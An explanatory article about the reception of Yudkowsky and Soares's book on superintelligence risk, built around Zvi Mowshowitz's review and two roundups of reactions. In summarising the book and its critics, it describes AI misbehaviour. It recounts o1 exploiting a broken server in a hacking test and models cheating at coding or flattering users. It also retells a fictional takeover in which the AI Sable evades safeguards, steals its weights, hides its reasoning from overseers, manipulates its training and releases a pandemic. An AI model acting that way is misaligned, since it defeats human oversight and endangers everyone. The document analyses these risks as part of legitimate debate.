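# Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup of reactions to "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

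## The book and Mowshowitz's three posts about it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at essentially all mental tasks and could defeat humanity in a conflict. Little, Brown published it in the United States on 16 September 2025, and the British edition came out two days later. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. From 2000 to about 2022, MIRI worked mostly on technical research into how to build such AI without catastrophe. It has since turned to warning the public, and MIRI (2025) describes the book as the focus of that work in 2025.

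Zvi Mowshowitz writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He wrote about other subjects before switching the blog to AI, as a reader from that time mentions in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*. He now publishes a numbered weekly post on AI news along with longer essays. In September 2025 he devoted three posts to the book. In the first of these described here, *Book Review*, Mowshowitz (2025) called it the best treatment of the problem he had seen for non-experts. The other two were roundups, where he quoted or linked to other people's reactions and gave his opinion of them.

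### What the book claims

The title is short for a claim on page 7 that if any company or group anywhere builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything remotely like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares mean this literally, but they give no date. They consider the timing of an invention hard to predict, but think the outcome of building superintelligence soon is easy to predict for anyone with enough background. They say progress could be quick, because an AI able to help build a smarter AI might set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI.

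Their argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers begin with enormous arrays of random numbers, called weights, and run an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts them until the system's output fits the training data. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, and nobody can yet infer much of it from the finished weights. Yudkowsky and Soares call this growing an AI rather than crafting one, and compare understanding a model from its weights to predicting a person from their DNA.

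They argue that training of this kind produces systems that want things, though only in the sense that the chess program Stockfish wants to win. A system trained to succeed at difficult tasks develops a habit of steering towards goals, because "wanting is an effective strategy for doing" (page 47). Mowshowitz's review gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which had to retrieve a hidden string of text in a hacking exercise. The target server was down by mistake, and the model found a way to start it so that it would return the string directly.

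The book uses evolution as an analogy for how such a system comes to want things. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet it produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. Mowshowitz restates the point schematically. The makers want Y but train on X, which only approximates Y. The system acquires drives A to E, which together happened to produce X during training. When circumstances change and A no longer leads to X, the system still pursues A. The goal can therefore change in two places, between Y and X and between X and the drives, and the book concludes on page 74 that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend. The rest of the argument depends heavily on this step, since an AI that reliably wanted what people want would be no threat however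 clever it was.

The book then argues that a superintelligence's strange goals would be fatal to humans. It considers whether people might remain worth keeping as workers, trading partners or pets, and argues that for almost any goal, a superintelligence could find or make something that served that goal better. In the book's account, the superintelligence would not leave humans alone even if it bore them no malice, because they occupy matter and energy it could use, and they might launch nuclear weapons or build a rival.

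The last step in the argument is that engineers usually learn from failures, but a failed superintelligence would not allow a correction. The book compares the problem to launching a space probe, which nobody can fetch back to fix. "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test", it says on page 161, adding that any clever scheme for getting a second shot would itself have to work the first time. Weaker systems can be tested beforehand, but according to the book, those tests probably would not reveal enough about the system that matters.

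*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this case in three parts. The first explains how companies grow AIs, what such AIs would want and why that would be fatal. The second is a story about one way an AI named Sable might cause extinction. In the third, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the problem of having only one attempt and set out their proposals, chiefly a worldwide, treaty-enforced halt to frontier AI development (the ban). They also admit that MIRI's earlier warnings had some unwelcome effects. For example, the founders of what became Google DeepMind met their first major funder at a MIRI conference.

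### The three posts

Mowshowitz accidentally sent his review to subscribers on Friday 12 September, four days before the book came out. He then held it back and published it as planned on the 19th. His first roundup, *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* (the second "Anyone" is his slip), came out on Wednesday 17 September. The second, *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is dated 23 September.

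Mowshowitz arranged the first roundup roughly from most to least favorable. It opens with endorsements from the book's website, followed by positive reviews and a short list of audio and video interviews. The "Friendly Skeptical Reviews" section contains only one actual review, by Shakeel Hashim, who agreed with the book's message but found the prose painful. The rest of that section is a long argument, mostly in short social media posts, about Yudkowsky's style and whether his view is extreme. The roundup ends with three "actively negative" reviews, one by the economist Robin Hanson and the others in the *New York Times* and *New Scientist*.

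By the second roundup, there was more substantial criticism. After sales figures and two groups of favourable reactions, one headed "Guarded Positive Reactions", Mowshowitz gave individual critics their own sections. He placed a section between these for replies from people who thought the complaints about the book were unfair or beside the point. He put his verdict in some of the headings, such as "Will MacAskill Offers Disappointing Arguments".

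The groups are a poor guide to who accepts the title claim. Matthew Yglesias, a political commentator, is among the positive reviewers because he recommended the book and thinks building superintelligence on present understanding would be profoundly dangerous. But he doubts that superintelligence is imminent and does not believe that the odds of survival are zero. (Nor do the authors, who put them at about 0.5% to 2%, according to comments that Mowshowitz passes on.) Mowshowitz also listed the physicist Michael Nielsen as positive, since Nielsen gave the book five stars, though he saw significant holes in its central argument. In both cases "positive" means that the writer wanted other people to read the book, so a tally of the headings would overstate agreement with it.

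Mowshowitz meant the second roundup to be the last. He said in it that further reactions would have to meet a higher standard and would go into his weekly posts, unless one was of very high quality and raised important new arguments.

### Where Mowshowitz himself stands

Mowshowitz is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone would die. In his review he says he would add "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees, and the subtitle of his first roundup also includes the word. He accepts that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident, but thinks their mistake is reasonable and their standards of reasoning are higher than those of most of their critics.

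Mowshowitz says "probably" largely because of an idea he attributes to Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models. As Mowshowitz understands it, a developer who did something much smarter than the standard training recipe, perhaps a better version of what Anthropic did with its model Claude Opus 3, might get an AI that aims at what its makers should have meant. Such an AI would help correct errors in its own instructions, so the first attempt would not have to be exact. Mowshowitz is not optimistic that anyone will succeed at this, or that it is feasible with anything like current techniques. Still, he writes, "I can imagine worlds in which this works", which he will not say of the other technical plans he has seen. He also has some hope because AI seems likely to spend years, not days, between the level of a dull human and that of a brilliant one, and researchers could use that time.

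Mowshowitz does not put a number on "probably" in any of the three posts. The closest he comes is taking 98% as a stand-in for Yudkowsky's confidence that everyone would die, which he calls extreme but "a lot less absurd than 2%". That comparison works against people who are sure all will be well, but does little against critics in between. The one critic whose estimate he reports, a blogger called Nostream, put the risk at 10% to 20%. Mowshowitz answered that at those odds he would still favour not building superintelligence for a while, if there were a way to hold off. His practical conclusion therefore requires a much lower risk than "probably", which helps explain why he so often treats disagreement about the size of the risk as secondary.

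Mowshowitz disagrees with the authors more on policy. He calls the ban "an extreme thing that I don't endorse", but insists that people who think it necessary should say so. He wants enough transparency, government expertise and diplomatic groundwork to make a treaty possible if one became necessary. He had argued the same in *AI #117* in May 2025, warning that the will to pause might arrive only once a pause had become impossible or ruinously expensive. Unlike the authors, he also believes that smaller measures could make a real difference.

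Clara Collier described this position accurately in *More Was Possible*, her Asterisk review, which Mowshowitz judged harshly. She named him and the blogger Scott Alexander as people who recommend the book to general readers while being much less certain of its main premise. She thought this was a mistake, arguing that the details matter and that people are tempted to embrace the book because they assume anything that draws attention to AI risk must be good.

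### How he judges a review

Mowshowitz never lists his criteria for judging reviews, but he applies the same few repeatedly. He wants reviewers to ask whether the claim in the book's title is true. He took this from Kelsey Piper, who wrote in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that nothing else about such a book matters by comparison. He gives little weight to complaints about tone, parables or the authors' reputation unless the reviewer also answers that question.

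He also wants critics to describe the book correctly, and his most common objection is that they don't. In the second roundup he says repeatedly that a critic has attacked something the argument does not rely on. One reader asked in the comments what the argument does rely on. The question is fair, because a defender who can always disown the premise under attack is hard to refute. Mowshowitz comes closest to answering it in the same post, where he rewrites a three-premise summary by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to match his own reading of the book. The first premise in his version is that superintelligence could arrive soon. The second is that, if its makers use anything like current techniques, it will in effect maximise some goal and rearrange matter to that end in ways humans are unlikely to survive. The third is that, if the makers got it wrong, it will be too late to stop it.

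Finally, he asks people to say what they themselves believe. Marcus called the book deeply flawed, and Mowshowitz rejected nearly all of his counterarguments, yet he praised the review warmly because Marcus kept to the important question and said plainly what he thought. So he does not use the criteria only to reward agreement. The last criterion is open to abuse, though, because readers of the roundups cannot check claims about other people's motives, such as Mowshowitz's claim that fears about credibility or respectability "motivate many attacks on the book". He is sometimes just as brief on substance. He responds to Marcus's doubt that an AI would be sure to win a conflict mainly by saying that he has answered that kind of objection many times elsewhere and is very confident it is wrong.

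### Whose reactions he collected

The roundups collect reactions Mowshowitz came across, so they are not a survey. He describes the negative reactions in the first one as "those I saw", and what he saw was mostly social media posts and essays by people who were already arguing about AI risk. Some had a stake in the book. Richard Korzekwa says he helped with the launch in the long endorsement that Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz flags two other contributors as biased, but not Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes arguing that the authors' position is less extreme than many common opinions about AI. Habryka made the book's website, according to Soares (2025), in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*.

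A "we" in the first roundup raises the question of whether Mowshowitz had a stake as well, but there is no other evidence that he helped to write the book's online supplement. Janus had remarked that the supplement used rather tame examples of alien behaviour in AIs. Mowshowitz agreed, and explained that "we went with behaviors that are enough to make the point", so that readers would believe them. MIRI credits the supplement to "Mitch, Rob, and the rest of the MIRI communications team", with help from its governance team on a draft treaty. The acknowledgements in MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) do not name him either, although MIRI calls that list woefully incomplete. In MIRI's *Resources for Introduction*, "we" means the book's authors, and in his second roundup Mowshowitz refers to the supplement as part of their writings. He may have given informal advice,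 or he may have been speaking for his side.

Mowshowitz's omissions seem to reflect his reading habits more than a preference for praise. The roundups leave out Adam Becker's hostile review in *The Atlantic*, published four days before the second roundup, but they also leave out pieces in *The Times* of London and the *San Francisco Chronicle* that MIRI named on release day as among its favourites.

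A more serious gap emerged later on the forum LessWrong, where John Pressman, a critic who thinks alignment is much easier than the book claims, objected to how the second roundup had treated his review. In a comment on *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz conceded that his response had been "a miss in at least some ways, which is on me". He said he found Pressman's statements hard to parse and had mostly stopped trying when a first attempt failed. He also admitted avoiding what he called "the entire Janus-style crowd" because he expected them to lecture him. Pressman replied that he and Janus differ a good deal. They are the two writers whose ideas Mowshowitz connects with his own lower estimate of the difficulty, so he had engaged least with some of the people best placed to tell him how much weight to give his "probably".

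## Endorsements, press coverage and sales

### The endorsements

Mowshowitz copied eleven endorsements of the book into his first roundup. Many came from people who do not usually take part in arguments about AI risk, including Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry. Others came from the security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Several endorsers had held national security posts, among them Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

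Few of the eleven say they believe the title claim. Wolfsthal comes closest, saying the book makes a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Bernanke wrote only of risks that advanced AI "could pose", and Bengio only of possibilities worth exploring. Shanahan doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction, but he says this may be a failure of imagination and wants precautions against the worst case anyway. Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, praised the book's explanation of why the current path is extremely dangerous. Later in the roundup, he says he disagrees "quite strongly" with Yudkowsky but does not think Yudkowsky is obviously wrong.

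A longer page on the website, *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had 23 endorsements in December 2025. Several of the blurbs were shortened for the other set, mostly without distorting them. Shanahan's full text is a little less enthusiastic than the short one, since it calls the book valuable "regardless of where one stands" on its central argument. The actor Patton Oswalt's endorsement contradicts the book. He writes of AI that "it's too late to stop it" and recommends the book as a survival guide, but Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it to get superintelligence stopped.

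Endorsements selected by a publisher are poor evidence of what experts think, because publishers don't list the people who declined. They do show that some people with reputations to lose were willing to publicly praise a book with this title, including some who doubted its conclusion. Richard Korzekwa, who helped with the launch, described Schneier and Bernanke as serious people who don't accept every argument but agree that the subject can't be ignored.

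### The campaign

The book's advertisements used the slogan "we wish we were exaggerating", and Mowshowitz vouches that the authors mean it. The physician Mark Huntington (2026) notes in his review for the journal *Family Medicine* that the book's chapters link by QR code to MIRI's online supplement.

Yudkowsky and Soares kept the book short by leaving some answers to the supplement. In Transformer, an AI news site, Shakeel Hashim complained that they never explain convincingly why humans keep monkeys around if a superintelligence would not keep humans. A commenter replied with a link to a page of the supplement about why people still have horses. That may be a good answer, but Hashim was reviewing the book, and readers who never open the supplement won't see it.

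Mowshowitz listed four recordings in his first roundup, including an hour-long interview by Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor and an episode of the technology podcast *Hard Fork*. Much bigger platforms also covered the book. MIRI (2025) named CNN, ABC, NPR, CBS, *The Ezra Klein Show* and Sam Harris's podcast in its December newsletter, and elsewhere put the total views of the authors' appearances in the millions. Far more people have probably heard the argument in an interview than have read the book.

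### Newspapers and magazines

The *New York Times* covered the book twice. Mowshowitz thought Kevin Roose's profile of Yudkowsky was a basic recitation of facts, but "fair, mostly accurate and in good faith", which he considered great for a *Times* profile. He called the newspaper's review "highly unkind, also inaccurate". According to Simanaitis's *A.I. Primers* (2025), the reviewer was Stephen Marche, who covered three AI books in one article. Marcus reports in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* that the *Times* likened the book to Scientology.

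To support the charge that Marche's review was inaccurate, Mowshowitz quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. The review had complained that the book "fails to define the terms of its discussion", naming "superintelligence" and "intelligence". Adler answered that the book defines "superintelligence" on page 4 and "intelligence" on page 20. A passage collected on a fan wiki for the blog *Astral Codex Ten* also points to page 4. Marche was plainly wrong to say that the book had no definitions, though Adler said it would be fair to complain that they were too loose to support the argument.

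Mowshowitz is less convincing in his response to Jacob Aron, whose review appeared in *New Scientist* on 8 September, before the book was out. Aron called the book's arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed. Mowshowitz objects that he "never explains why they are flawed, let alone fatally", then makes an exception for what Aron wrote about the meaning of "wanting". That exception is important because the book depends on the claim that trained systems come to want things, so a sound objection to that claim could well be fatal. Mowshowitz says that the book answers Aron in detail, and it does use the word only in the limited sense that fits the chess engine Stockfish. But in that case he should object that Aron's explanation is bad, not that it is missing.

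Mowshowitz's two roundups don't include reviews from several other major outlets, some of which were published after he had stopped collecting. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) came out the day before his second post. Its reviewer listed failed predictions of catastrophe, including Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but pointed out that someone can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". The *Washington Post*'s reviewer, excerpted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, was less forgiving and called the book more a polemic than a manual, with vague instructions and belabored arguments.

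In Britain, the *Spectator* published one of the harshest reviews. Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis" and terrible geopolitics. He granted that it "deftly explains how current models work", but thought it didn't explain how we would get from those to an AI that could kill everyone. In the *New Zealand Listener*, McLauchlan (2025), in *Book of the Day*, listed several reasons for comfort, including GPT-5's criticism that the book's case was speculative. He remarked of GPT-5's criticisms that "it would say that, wouldn't it?" and seemed unable to take comfort in any of the reasons he listed.

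Several of these reviewers wrote at length about Yudkowsky himself. Ball and McLauchlan both mention his Harry Potter fan fiction, and Ball adds a murder case involving a rationalist splinter group. The *Post* reviewer describes Roko's Basilisk, a notorious thought experiment from the forum Yudkowsky founded, but concedes that the book mostly avoids such ideas. Kelsey Piper had warned in The Argument that reviewers would be tempted to write about the author or the cultural moment. This makes Mowshowitz's impatience with the press easier to understand, although Ball and McLauchlan also addressed whether the book's claim is true.

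Specialist and political magazines continued to cover the book. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* dismissed its case as "a daisy chain of thought experiments". In December, the national security site *Lawfare* published a long review by Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. MIRI described journalists' reactions as often polarized, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it.

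### Sales and what MIRI got for its money

A week after publication, Mowshowitz reported that the book had reached 8th place in nonfiction on Apple Books and 2nd in the UK. Its average ratings were 4.8 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads. Early ratings like these come largely from people keen enough to buy the book at once, so they are weak evidence of what general readers would think. The average on its Apple Books page was still 4.7 in February 2026, but from only 78 ratings.

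Mowshowitz could say only that people expected the book to make the *New York Times* bestseller list, because the list runs about two weeks behind sales. The book appeared on the 5 October list, and MIRI says it peaked at 7th in nonfiction. *The New Yorker* and the *Guardian* later put it among their best books of the year. *MIRI Newsletter 125* announced Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian editions, with Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese to follow in spring 2026.

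MIRI's December 2025 fundraising post gives the book's list position but not the number of copies sold, which can't be calculated from the rank because rank depends on what else was selling that week. According to the post, the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had brought in. MIRI had expected this loss because it meant the book to raise an alarm.

MIRI says it is too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. It reports that conversations with policymakers had become more productive than a year earlier, and that members of Congress had told its staff the book influenced their thinking. MIRI was asking for donations at the time, and it does not name the members of Congress.

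MIRI sought $6 million in its 2025 fundraiser and raised about $3.4 million, or 56% of the goal. Individual donors gave $1.8 million, and most of the rest came from a matching grant. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) calls this the strongest fundraising result in its history. The book's contribution is hard to determine because MIRI had last run a fundraiser in 2019, and both its strategy and public interest in AI had changed a great deal since then.

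### The quarrel over the prose

Many people who followed the debate closely argued about whether the book was well written. Hashim, who agreed with its message, called it "such a chore to read" and found the prose "unbearably smug and self-satisfied". He thought five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl were too many, and that the book didn't adequately explain technical terms such as "model distillation". Another reader who had looked forward to the book called it "poorly written and vague" in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

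Readers disagreed about which part of the book was better. Piper thought the writing was weak in the first half and stronger in the second, according to Mowshowitz. Timothy Lee, a journalist, was surprised by how well written the book was and liked the first few chapters best, but the argument did not persuade him. His review in Understanding AI is titled *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Hashim, by contrast, accepted the book's message but disliked the prose, so at least for these two, complaints about style were not a cover for disagreement.

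The parables that open many of the chapters drew the most criticism. One has alien birds argue about the right number of stones in a nest, to show how strange another mind's values could be. The *Washington Post*'s reviewer said the parables "sometimes read like gibberish". Ball compared them to "a school play about road safety" and noticed that the sceptics in them tend to scoff at a wiser character shortly before dying horribly. John Pressman objected that a real and urgent threat "does not begin with Once Upon a Time".

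Mowshowitz liked the style but accepted that not everyone would. He argued that much of what looks like bad or obvious writing about AI is "necessary shadowboxing" against misreadings, some deliberate and some from honest confusion that a writer would never have imagined. This is a good explanation for a sentence that Hashim mocked, in which the authors ask readers to imagine something and immediately assure them that it never happened, "it being just a parable". Yudkowsky has spent years answering people who treat his thought experiments as forecasts. The argument is a weaker defence of including such sentences in a book for the public, since most of its readers have never misread him and must read his replies to people who did.

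### Readers who were new to the subject

Clara Collier wrote in Asterisk that the book was addressed to the "sane and happy majority" who have not followed these debates, and that she couldn't begin to guess whether it would convince them. Most of the people in the roundups could guess no better, but a few reviews by outsiders give some direct evidence.

Two of the outside reviewers were doctors. Euan Lawson, editor of the *British Journal of General Practice*, wrote on the journal's website in October 2025 that the message sounded melodramatic, but that he found the authors "grimly persuasive". Huntington judged the tone "not shrill" and considered human extinction a proper concern for family physicians. A third outsider, a blogger at Occam's Typewriter, called it "the best book I wish I had never read" in *Who's Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). The blogger found the case very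 persuasive, but thought the passages about boiling oceans and strip-mining the solar system damaged the authors' credibility with people unused to science fiction.

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is the fullest account, by a reader with a background in social science and national security. The reviewer had previously thought extinction from AI far-fetched, and suspected AI executives of talking about it to make their products sound impressive. The reviewer dropped that suspicion after reading the book, because its authors seemed sincere and proposed something that would cost the companies money. The reviewer did not find the book convincing, but came away closer to worrying about extinction. Asked about this in the comments, the reviewer accepted at least a 10% chance of something very bad, such as most people dying or suffering severely, and would "instantly"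 press a pause button that had no side effects. But the reviewer could think of nobody to recommend the book to, and found it pleasant to read but with distracting parables and very little factual information about AI.

Jeremy Williams, who writes about environmental issues, was the least persuaded. He found the title so hyperbolic that he left a free copy unread until people he respected kept mentioning the book. In his November 2026 review, he says he learned something about how machine learning works and enjoyed the fables and brisk pace. But he did not see why a superintelligence would want to consume everything, disliked the authors' "cocksure confidence", and thought books like this one polarise the debate.

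None of the five reviewers found the book a chore, which suggests Hashim was right that what grated on him might appeal to general readers. Five reviews can't support much beyond that, especially since the reviewers all finished the book and cared enough to write about it, and the semi-outsider already read *Astral Codex Ten*. Three were largely persuaded. The other two mainly objected to the same step in the argument, from an AI with strange goals to an AI that would use up everything within reach.

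## Objections to the book's argument and how they fared

### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

In Asterisk, Clara Collier objected to the claim that humanity gets only one attempt. She argued that this holds only if the first superintelligence is so unlike earlier AIs that studying them teaches nothing about it, which would require an abrupt jump in ability from one AI system to the next. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, then in her view "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". She pointed out that recent progress had followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it.

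Mowshowitz found Collier's review very disappointing. He replied that the book does not depend on an intelligence explosion, and said that reading her criticism felt "like arguing with a phantom". He also doubted that gradual progress would bring extra attempts. He wrote that what people now call slow is still remarkably fast, so developers will get many clear warnings, ignore them and then make their single attempt.

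Mowshowitz misstated the book's argument when he defended it against Collier, who had asked why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't explain why an intelligence explosion was likely. He answered that they were only arguing about what would happen if one occurred. A reader on LessWrong noticed that this would let anyone who doubts an explosion ignore the book. Another reader corrected the claim, saying the argument depends only on somebody ending up with overwhelming superintelligence, whether or not through an explosion. The correction agrees with the title claim and with what Mowshowitz had said about Collier's review a few lines earlier.

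Max Harms, who works at MIRI, gave a fuller defence in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He took a list of the book's main points from a review by the forecaster Peter Wildeford and asked which of them depended on an intelligence explosion. He thought the first four, including that AI minds are alien and that nearly any AI will want power, held at any speed of progress. The fifth point was that people get only one attempt, and here he compared superintelligence to a killer asteroid. People already have spacecraft and relevant experience, but they still get one try at deflecting it because a miss would kill everyone. Harms accepted that a weaker AI's failed takeover might teach researchers something, but he argued that it would not give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

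Collier replied in the comments, agreeing that her language about the explosion was "not accurate", and the complaint in her review is now about "fast takeoff", a sharp rise from below human ability to above it. But she kept the claim that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and the ones before it. She also said she would agree with a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high, but Yudkowsky and Soares had set themselves the harder task of showing that nothing anyone plans to do can work.

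### The Sable story as a test

Mowshowitz and Harms are right that the takeover in the story in the middle of the book involves no intelligence explosion. A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and sets it to think for sixteen hours overnight. By then, as Kraus notes, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Sable gets around its safeguards, steals a copy of its own weights, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a superintelligence only after people have lost control.

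It is harder to say whether the book's scenario involves a sudden jump in capability. Collier wrote that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a new ability and desire to escape. Another commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputed nearly every detail, arguing that earlier AIs in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining, that Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, had built the private machine language in which it reasons, and that the technical advances behind Sable were about as large as those between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Collier admitted she should have been more specific about the language, but pointed to page 123, where Sable's thoughts shift into a further form that its overseers can't read. Sable also learns to steer its own training, which no earlier model in the story could do. The commenter granted that this was a new capability and that reality would probably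 be "a bit more continuous" than the story.

The story does contain a jump, but perhaps not a larger one than real AI companies have made. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that Yudkowsky and Soares modelled the overnight run on OpenAI's o3, and he suggested the Riemann hypothesis as a likely milestone of the same kind. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved it. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that one week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. Alpöge's timeline of the advances that led to the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November.

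This gives both sides some support. AI can evidently advance years faster than expected, so a surprise as large as Sable is not far-fetched. But an AI has now done the mathematics that Sable does in the story without taking over the world. Collier had doubted that deep technical ability would arrive together with superhuman long-term planning and a drive for power, and so far it hasn't. Yudkowsky was not reassured. He compared the proof to a company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which is not weapons-grade but comes from a process that might soon produce uranium that is.

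Harms is right on this narrow point, because whether there is only one attempt depends on the consequence of failing. Even if AIs improve in tiny steps, one of them will be the first that could win. Bensinger gave the example of a general who receives one new soldier a day. The general's good behaviour with ten soldiers is little evidence of what he will do with an army.

But small steps do affect how much people can learn from the earlier tests. If the last safe AI is almost identical to the first dangerous one, anyone who expects the tests to be misleading needs a further reason, such as that the AI will behave differently once it can win. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the AI's motives and doesn't follow from its power alone. Mowshowitz was right that the explosion is irrelevant but too quick to say the same of the jump. Harms himself eventually agreed with Collier that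 the book doesn't show that everyone would certainly die.

Later reviewers made the same objection without the error about the explosion. Kraus complained that Yudkowsky and Soares give no clear reason for a "clean break" between AIs that people can study safely and AIs that nobody can stop. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued that there is a large middle ground. Their example is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut off but which could not conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through this middle ground while people find and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The three founded Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. All of OpenAI's fixes also came after failures that people could survive, and the two sides disagree about whether that will continue.

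### Evolution and imperfect alignment

The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, also thought the book relied on a discontinuity, and Mowshowitz again flatly denied it. MacAskill's other objections to the reasoning were about how an AI gets its goals and how much it matters if they come out slightly wrong.

He thought evolution was a reasonable way to explain AI training to a layperson but a bad guide to how hard alignment is. Unlike evolution, developers are trying to produce something that behaves well in new surroundings. They can test an AI in many carefully chosen situations, shape it in fine detail, look inside it to a limited extent and train it away from wanting power. Mowshowitz said only that the book and many other writings answer this robustly.

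One LessWrong writer gave a better answer, arguing that the evolution analogy shows only that the link between training and goals is complicated. In this account, the pessimism comes from the additional premises that developers will find some of the complications hard to spot or fix, and that others will appear only after an AI has reflected on itself or built new AIs. MacAskill's tools would have to work on those later complications too. Another commenter doubted that the book separates the steps so carefully. Not separating them seems fair for a popular book, but it leaves the later premises with little support there.

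Barnett and colleagues developed the objection about evolution further. Natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome, which holds none of what a creature learns in its lifetime. AI training adjusts every number in the network directly, so they think it more closely resembles a child's upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They also described all the evidence of "alien drives" in the book's online supplement, such as models that cheat at coding or flatter users, as "distinctly human, not alien". A reader replied that this hardly matters, since one selfish human with superintelligence would be dangerous enough. That is a good reply to the objection about the word "alien", but not to the claim that training usually produces roughly what the trainers aimed for.

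The same three writers called the book's theory unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a friendly chatbot is weak evidence of friendly goals because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues replied that the same reasoning would cast suspicion on a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since he might be planning to poison everyone. But people already know a great deal about one another's motives, while how much anyone knows about an AI's motives is in dispute. Their stronger objection is that the theory makes few predictions that would distinguish it from its rivals before it is too late.

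Robin Hanson had a related worry, that the book's argument would condemn almost any change. He doubted that we can predict "nothing at all" about a mind from how it was trained. Mowshowitz replied that the book never claims this, which is literally true, although it does call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict". Hanson also thought happy minds might be common, so a future run by AIs could still have value. Mowshowitz answered that he would consider some imaginable worlds worthless even if they contained happy minds. Neither of Hanson's objections shows that people would survive, which is what the title claim is about.

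MacAskill argued that an imperfectly aligned AI might still be averse to risk, and so prefer a guaranteed reward to a gamble on taking over. Mowshowitz called this "at best deeply confused", though he admitted he was guessing at what MacAskill meant. He asked whether humans are risk averse, presumably to point out that people seize power anyway. Bensinger replied more fully that caution restrains an AI only while takeover is the riskier choice. A powerful AI might consider it riskier to leave people in charge, since they could build a less cautious rival. MacAskill later answered that none of this made takeover overwhelmingly likely. He put the risk at roughly 1% to 10%, and asked how anyone could be so sure that all the work people might do beforehand would not be enough.

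### Malice and long odds

Mowshowitz quotes Gary Marcus, who reduced the book to three premises: superintelligence will inevitably come, any AI smarter than every human will inevitably seek to eliminate all humans, and nothing can stop this except not building it. In Mowshowitz's rewrite, superintelligence only might come, and the AI need not intend to kill anyone.

Marcus took comfort in the fact that existing AIs have shown no malice, but that is little comfort if indifference is enough for an AI to kill everyone. People destroy many things they don't hate, and Mowshowitz adds that earlier AIs lacked the power to carry out plans that left no room for humans. Mowshowitz is right about what the book claims. A reader of the second roundup raised a more practical objection, that computer hardware wears out and replacing it takes a supply chain of tens of millions of people, so a sensible AI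 would keep those people alive and under control. The book's answer depends on the AI first inventing machines that can replace them, as Sable does in the book's scenario.

Marcus also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of a statistical mistake. He argued that their scenarios require so many unlikely things to happen that "you wind up with really long odds". Mowshowitz replied that the AI in the book tries several routes, keeps backups and expects many of its moves to fail.

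Suppose, using invented numbers, that a takeover needs five steps and each has a 60% chance of working. The chance that all five work is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the AI can try each step up to three times, and every try is independent of the others, the chance that all three tries at a step fail is 0.4³, or 6.4%. Each step then works 93.6% of the time, and the whole plan works about 72% of the time.

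Real tries are rarely independent, though. Collier suggested that an AI's biological weapons might fail because computer simulations were not accurate enough, and in that case the third design would probably fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose each step has a 20% chance of being impossible, and each try at a possible step works 75% of the time. A single try still succeeds 60% of the time, but the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is now only 79%, and the whole plan succeeds about 30% of the time. That figure would be lower still if a failed try alerted people who then shut the AI down. Marcus is wrong that a plan with many steps must be unlikely to succeed, but backup plans alone don't make success nearly certain.

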